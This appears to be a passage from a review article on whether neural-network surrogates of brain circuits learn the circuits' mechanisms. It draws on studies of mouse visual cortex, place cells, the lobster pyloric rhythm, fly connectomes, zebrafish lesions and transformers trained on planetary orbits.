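Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, had more success. They trained one large network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that watched natural videos. The network also receives the animal's eye position, running speed and pupil size. They froze its central part, the core, and fitted only the outer parts to each new mouse, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video. They tested the fitted networks on types of stimulus absent from all the training, including still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise.

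With 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse, the network's predictions for the striped patches typically had a correlation above 0.55 with the recorded responses, after correction for noise. That corresponds to about 30 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The network also predicted preferences that neuroscientists usually measure with artificial patterns. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation preference, the predicted and measured orientations typically differed by 4 degrees.

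Each new mouse is also a changed circuit, and earlier training helped a great deal in this case. Networks of the same design trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to match the 16-minute result. Earlier training may have helped so little with the artificial circuits of Liu and colleagues because new data were plentiful. Liu and colleagues do not report retraining with only a few examples. Another possible reason is that the mice have similar visual systems, while the noise in the artificial circuit followed no pattern that a network could reuse.

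The network did this well even though it handles stimuli differently from the mouse. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found this difference by examining the network's internal stages in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, and it makes the network only a "partial digital twin".

### Why some networks cope better than others

Wang and colleagues attribute their network's accuracy mainly to its much larger dataset. Removing the part that tracks the animal's viewpoint or the part that tracks its behaviour lowered accuracy by less than 3 percent each, while training with squared error instead of a loss suited to spike counts lowered it by 9.6 percent. But the comparison with single-mouse networks shows that a network can reach a fair score on new stimuli without data from many animals. Variety within the training stimuli may matter more. Natural videos contain edges at every orientation,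 moving in every direction and at many contrasts, so striped patches and moving noise mostly recombine features the network has already seen. Madan and colleagues removed one end of a range from the training set, which makes responses to their photographs harder to predict than the photographs' ordinary appearance suggests.

A change in stimuli can also be too small to make a surrogate's predictions worse. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, models of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, predicted responses to photographs and to four kinds of texture generated from them. Models trained on only one of these five kinds of image predicted responses to all five about equally well.

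In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) tested models at different distances from their training data in one experiment. They scanned eight people who had already viewed thousands of natural scenes, this time as they viewed 284 synthetic images, such as noise, gratings and single words. Models fitted to the natural scenes did best on new scenes of the same kind, worse on scenes that had evoked unusual brain responses, and worst on the synthetic images. Some of the gap arose because the test on new scenes of the same kind shared scanning sessions with the training data. When the team separated the sessions, the score on that test fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the score on synthetic images hardly changed.

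The choice of image network matters most when the stimuli are unfamiliar. Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks and found that how well a network recognised objects in unusual pictures did not predict how well it modelled neurons' responses to synthetic images. Deeper and wider networks did better, as did networks trained by momentum contrast, a method that needs no labels, and many of those trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Gifford and colleagues found the same advantage for momentum contrast when they modelled human visual areas with two networks of identical architecture, one trained with labels and one by momentum contrast. On natural scenes, the networks' scores differed by at most 5 percentage points, and each was ahead in some areas. On synthetic images, the gap reached 10 points, and the momentum-contrast network was ahead in both early and late areas.

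AlexNet, an older image network, outperformed a modern vision transformer in the early visual areas on natural scenes. On synthetic images, the transformer did better in those areas too, by up to 25 points. A modeller who chose between them for those areas by ordinary test score would therefore have picked the one that generalises worse.

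## What evidence would show that a network has learned the mechanism?

Almost every test described so far compares a network's outputs with a circuit's. Someone who says that a network has learned the circuit's mechanism could mean one of three things, each a stronger claim than the one before:

- The network gives the same outputs as the circuit on new inputs.
- The network's outputs also change in the same way as the circuit's when an experimenter alters something inside both, for example by silencing a neuron.
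- The network has the same parts as the circuit, joined by the same connections.

Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry say that their place-cell network learned the mapping, which is a claim about its outputs. Oláh and colleagues were also concerned with the network's internal operations. They expected a network with a neuron's "mechanistic operations" to handle unfamiliar inputs, but a network can do so without those operations.

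An experimenter has to know which part of the network corresponds to which part of the circuit to alter the same thing in both. Many surrogates have no part that corresponds to a particular neuron or connection.

### Altering the place-cell circuit

The place-cell surrogate takes boundary-cell rates as inputs, so silencing a boundary cell means setting one input to zero. In the circuit, silencing boundary cell $i$ lowers the rate of place cell $j$ by $A w_{ij} f_i$, as long as place cell $j$ stays above its threshold. Silencing any of the 85 boundary cells that do not connect to a given place cell should not change that cell's rate. A modeller could compare the surrogate's changes with the circuit's for every boundary cell at all 10,000 positions in the training room. This makes a million comparisons for each place cell and takes a graphics processor seconds. In the two-cell example, the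 network that returns $a$ would fail this test, because silencing $b$ does not change its output.

Other changes are harder to express.

| Change to the circuit | Equivalent in the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Silence a boundary cell | Set its input to zero |
| Halve one connection | Halve the boundary cell's input and read only the place cell at the other end |
| Reverse the sign of a connection | Enter a negative rate, which never occurred in training |
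| Add a connection | None |
| Raise a place cell's threshold | Subtract the increase from its output and turn negative results into zero |
| Lower a place cell's threshold | None |

No single weight in the MLP corresponds to a connection in the circuit, because each boundary cell's rate enters through 256 weights and the units they lead to feed all ten place cells. Halving an input has the same effect as halving a connection only because the circuit has a single layer of connections, where the place cell receives the product of strength and rate. In the artificial circuits with four hidden layers, most connections carry signals that are not inputs, so halving an input cannot reproduce the effect of halving one of those connections.

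The threshold cannot be lowered in the surrogate because the training data do not show how far below threshold a cell's input is. The place cell that fires in the south-west corner has a weighted sum of 1 along most of the west wall and about 0 in the middle of the room. Both are below its threshold of 1.2, so a network trained on its output gets no information that distinguishes the two places. If a drug lowered the threshold to 0.9, the circuit's cell would start firing all along the west wall.

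### Different circuits with nearly the same output

Even small circuits can differ internally and still produce almost the same output. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons in a lobster's nervous system fire bursts in turn. Their model has three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

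To decide which of these circuits behaved like a lobster's, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 animals. They found 452,516 model circuits, or 2.2 percent, that fell within the animals' usual range on all 15. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak. They then picked one circuit with a medium-paced rhythm and found 633 circuits within 10 percent of it on every feature. Across those 633, most of the synapses still covered the whole range of strengths.

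Part of the reason is that only six of the 15 features are independent, since seven are other features divided by the cycle length and two more are differences between features. Six numbers are too few to determine seven synapse strengths and three choices of neuron. A full record of the voltages would narrow the possibilities, and so would disturbing the circuit. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that injecting current into a rhythmic circuit can shift its timing in a way that reveals the strengths of individual connections.

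In the lobster model, hundreds of circuits with very different connections give nearly the same rhythm. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary this much from animal to animal, and whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. Their objection concerns real lobsters, so it doesn't apply to a surrogate, which imitates only the model.

### Does the best-fitting model have the right design?

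Neuroscientists often compare several networks with recordings and favour the one that fits best. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this method picks the right design when that design is known. They replaced the brain with each of six artificial image networks in turn and treated its activity as the recordings. Three of the networks were convolutional, one had recurrent connections, one was built mainly from MLPs, and one was a transformer, which lets every part of the image influence every other part. The candidates included a network of the correct design, usually trained from different random weights.

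They scored each candidate by fitting weighted sums of its units to the activity of 3,000 target units, using 3,200 images of synthetic objects. The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the six targets. When the target was ResNet18, which is purely feedforward, the recurrent network sometimes scored highest. If the target had been a brain, a researcher who took that result at face value would have concluded that it had recurrent connections.

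A second measure compares two networks by how similarly each responds to the two images in a pair. It always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes only narrowly. Neuroscientists never have an exact copy of the brain among their candidate models, so Han and colleagues removed the correct design and tested whether the scores could at least identify the right family, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. When the target was ResNet34, a convolutional network, the two families' scores did not differ significantly in seven layers by the similarity measure and in six by regression.

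AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted the activity of another AlexNet, which suggests a ceiling on these scores. If two networks of the same design score no higher, a high score on brain recordings is weak evidence that a network shares the brain's design. Han and colleagues recommend using more natural images, recordings from more neurons, and stimuli chosen so that the candidate designs would respond differently. A changed room is useful in the same way, but only when competing rules for a place cell predict different firing.

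### Finding the connections by choosing the inputs

Outputs can reveal a great deal more if the modeller chooses the inputs freely and knows the general form of the circuit. Inside its field, a place cell's rate rises in a straight line with each of its inputs:

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial f_i}=A\,w_{ij}$$

This gives a recipe for the place-cell circuit. An experimenter sets all 100 boundary cells to the same high rate and records the rates of the ten place cells, then repeats the recording with one boundary cell raised slightly, once for each boundary cell. The connection strengths average 1, so the sum over a place cell's 15 connections is almost certainly positive, and a high enough rate brings all ten place cells above threshold. After 101 runs, the increases give every product $A w_{ij}$, with zeros for the missing connections, and the starting rates then give the thresholds. Liu,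 Mavor-Parker and Barry's 10,000 positions are a much larger dataset, but in a single room the boundary cells never vary one at a time.

Even this recipe cannot separate $A$ from $w_{ij}$, and neither can any other experiment on outputs, because doubling $A$ and halving every connection leaves all the outputs unchanged.

Circuits with a hidden layer of rectifiers also leave traces in their outputs. Suppose

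$$F(x)=\sum_k \beta_k\,[\,w_k\cdot x+b_k\,]_+$$

The output has a crease wherever a hidden unit switches on. When the input crosses the crease of unit $k$, the slope jumps by $\beta_k w_k$. The direction of the jump gives the relative strengths of the unit's inputs, and the position of the crease gives the unit's offset. The scale is unknown, because doubling $w_k$ and $b_k$ while halving $\beta_k$ leaves the output unchanged. The order of the units is also arbitrary. With more layers, the creases of later units bend where they meet the creases of earlier ones, which helps assign units to layers.

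The method requires each unit to switch on or off within the range of the experiment, because a unit that doesn't leaves no crease. It also requires low noise, because the modeller estimates each slope from a small difference between two outputs. A simulated circuit can meet these conditions, but recordings from an animal are noisy, and the experimenter only partly controls the inputs. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) nevertheless aims to recover the inner structure of biological circuits, with the retina as the best-understood case. It presents the results as a way to produce and eliminate hypotheses, and leaves open how reliable the method is with limited data.

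Training an MLP on the circuit's outputs does not force its slopes to change at the same inputs as the circuit's. But the slopes are a good test of the trained surrogate. Throughout a place field, the network's slope should stay constant with respect to each of the 15 connected boundary cells and be zero for the other 85. Tests in changed rooms check these slopes only indirectly, through their combined effect on the firing rate.

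### Wiring as a constraint

Anatomists can now map which neurons connect to which in small brains, although such maps do not show how each neuron behaves. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) measured how much a map helps in modelling a circuit whose mechanism is known. The circuit has 36 units in three stages and belongs to a simulated zebrafish larva that swims along with moving stripes. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity, and the search favoured those with the lowest error on familiar kinds of stimulus. The training data covered three patterns of motion, and the team kept a fourth for testing.

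One search could use any design. The other received an outline of the three stages and a list of which first-stage units connect to which second-stage units, but not the strength of each connection or whether it excites or inhibits. To compare connections, the team calculated how much a small change in each unit's activity, which runs from 0 to 1, would alter every other unit's activity one step later. They then measured the total difference between these effects and those in the true circuit.

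| | Familiar stimuli: error | New stimulus: error | Mismatch in connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search, best program | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Free search, median of top 50 | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Search with wiring, best program | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Search with wiring, median of top 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The best program from the free search was nearly perfect on familiar stimuli but off by 14 percent of the full range on the new one. The typical program from that search was off by less than 1 percent on the new stimulus, and a modeller who looked only at outputs might well have accepted it. But its connections were almost as wrong as those of the best program. In this experiment, good predictions for a new stimulus did not show that a program had the right mechanism.

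The best free program predicted second-stage units from their own recent activity, but in the true circuit the second stage has no memory and depends entirely on the first. The shortcut probably works because activity changes little in a millisecond, so a unit's last value predicts its next one very well. The program written with the wiring recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and roughly how strong they are.

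Lueckmann and colleagues also altered the units directly, setting every unit to its maximum and watching the activity fade over 32 steps. The program with the wiring followed the true circuit closely, with an error of 0.04. The free program oscillated, with an error of 0.27 at rest and 0.29 during swimming. Even the program with the wiring lacks some of the circuit's parts, because it computes each second-stage unit with a small network of 32 hidden units instead of the circuit's own formula.

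A true mechanism can also predict less accurately than a wrong model. When the team removed the sensory input from the circuit's own equations, the equations predicted worse than simply assuming that activity would stay constant. Without input, the equations let the activity die away, while in the simulated fish the stripes kept driving it. Anyone who fits a network to recordings that leave out an important input could therefore reject the right model.

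In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fruit fly's motion pathways from their real wiring. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their properties, and the number of synapses sets the relative strength of each connection, which leaves 734 parameters to fit. The team fitted them by training the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recorded neural activity, and compared its predictions with results from 26 earlier studies. Of 32 cell types known to prefer light getting brighter or darker, the best version of the model correctly predicted the preference of 30.

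Fifty models with the same wiring, trained on the same task, did not all work the same way. For a cell type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in the fly, some models preferred upward motion, some downward, and some had no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The upward group did best, but its error was less than half a percent below the downward group's. In the downward group, two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for brighter and darker. Measuring T4c in a real fly is therefore enough to reject the downward group, and with it the wrong preferences of the two inhibitory types.

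Wiring constrains a circuit more tightly when its connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that sort handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, giving them the same wiring but not the connection strengths. The activity of matching neurons correlated at 0.85 when the networks had 10 percent of the possible connections, and at 0.38 when they had 80 percent. When the researchers also supplied a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

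Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general question with a "teacher" network that represents the brain and a "student" that learns to reproduce its activity. The two networks have the same connections, but their neurons have different properties. The connections alone often don't determine the neurons' activity, but recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity in the rest. The T4c example fits this result, since one measurement there determined the behaviour of two other cell types.

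### Lesions and swaps

Damaging a circuit provides data that an intact one cannot. Cheng, Jagannathan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational modeling of light processing in the habenula and dorsal raphe*, studied how zebrafish larvae respond to light. Cells in the habenula respond when a light goes on or off, and they influence the raphe, another brain region, whose activity normally drops in the light. The team killed selected habenula cells with a laser. Killing "on" cells in the upper habenula made light excite the raphe, while killing "on" cells in the lower habenula almost abolished the raphe's response to light. Killing "off" cells in the lower habenula made the raphe become active when the light went out.

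They then trained an MLP with six inputs, one for each type of habenula cell, and only two hidden units, for a total of 17 weights and offsets. The data covered the intact brain and the three lesions, with each lesion represented by an input fixed at zero. The typical error was between 0.012 and 0.015 for the intact brain and two of the lesions, and 0.044 for the remaining lesion. A single hidden unit was not enough, and several models built from differential equations had failed.

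The lesions resolved an ambiguity much like the one between opposite walls in the training room. Cells in the upper and lower parts respond to light in similar ways, so exchanging their weights would give nearly the right output for an intact brain, but not for the brains with lesions.

There is still little evidence that the network learned the circuit's mechanism. Cheng and colleagues interpolated its 39,604 rows of training data from about 400 measured points. For cross-validation, they held out some of the raphe neurons but never a whole lesion, so the good fits for lesions are fits to training data. They also assumed that killing one type of cell leaves the others unchanged. A proper test would be to lesion the upper "off" cells, which the team had not done, and compare the result with the network's prediction.

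A related test, which machine learning researchers call causal abstraction, swaps a value inside the network instead of removing a part. It is easiest to picture with a larger surrogate that receives the positions of the walls and has to compute the boundary cells' rates itself. Suppose the modeller believes that one component holds the rate of the cell that prefers a wall 50 centimetres to the west, and another holds the rate of the cell that prefers a wall 50 centimetres to the south. The modeller runs the network once with the animal in the south-west corner and once with it in the centre, where both rates are about zero. The modeller then copies the first component's value from the corner run into the centre run and lets the network finish its calculation.

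The circuit predicts that copying only the west-wall signal will leave the place cell silent, because its sum is 1, below its threshold of 1.2. Copying both signals should raise the sum to 2 and make the cell fire at 0.8. A network that recognised the corner as a single pattern could match the circuit's outputs in every ordinary room, but it would fail this test because it has no separate components for the two signals. The modeller has to choose the components using one set of positions and test them on another, because a long enough search will find components that work by chance.

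Swapping a value gives stronger evidence than reading it out. A probe, a weighted sum fitted to a network's inner activity, can show that a boundary cell's firing rate is present in the network even if the network never uses it.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which of these accounts a network learns when trained only on orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance.

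Vafa and colleagues tested how the trained network learns something new. In Newton's account, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine how they move afterwards. They made up 100 small tasks whose answers depend only on those quantities, trained the network further on each, and examined its answers for other orbits. A network that organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

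They also trained the network to predict the force itself, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on a cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

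Networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello gave a similar result. They chose a legal next move about 90 percent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to draw the board, the boards they drew contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept as much information about the board as their training required. Training likewise does little to make a place-cell surrogate keep track of a sum below threshold.

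Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the set-up was at fault. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels. Neighbouring labels started out with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which labels were close together, and it only partly did. They also blamed the network's long memory, since Newton's law needs only the last two positions. They trained networks on plain coordinates, varied how many past positions each network could use, and then fitted probes to the networks' internal activity.

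When the network's memory held 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When it held two, they recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force. The length of the memory therefore affected whether the same kind of network leaned towards Kepler's description of the orbit, by its shape, or Newton's, by force.

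This is good evidence that constraints on a network affect what it represents, but it is weaker evidence that the second network calculates with forces. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that predicts $r_{t+1}$ accurately from two positions therefore contains the parts of the force along each axis almost automatically, as a simple difference between its output and its inputs. The probes could find them whatever route the network took. The choice of two positions also came from knowing Newton's law in advance, so nobody could make the same choice for a circuit whose rule is unknown. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did not use swaps, which would show whether changing the supposed force changes the predicted orbit.

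### When the mechanism may not matter

The networks with longer memory also predicted better. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 points averages out the errors in individual points, while one that uses only the last two positions carries its errors into the next step. Someone who only wants to predict a planet's position has no reason to prefer the network that computes the force.

Many surrogates can be useful whether or not they have learned the mechanism. Zeng and colleagues used theirs to shortlist settings for a brain model and then ran the real simulator on the shortlist, so it did not matter how the surrogate reached its predictions. Zhang and Young's surrogate was accurate even though no part of it corresponded to a neuron. When a surrogate is fitted to a known circuit model, there is also no mechanism left to discover, because the modeller wrote the equations.

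Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that only a network with the true mechanism will stay accurate in conditions unlike those it was trained on, but their experiments did not include such conditions. The zebrafish results give this some support, since the programs with the right connections were also more accurate on the new stimulus. But broader training data could have helped the other programs too, and a simulator can easily generate more data.

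More data of the same kind will not help answer a question about a part the surrogate lacks, such as a single connection or a place cell's threshold.
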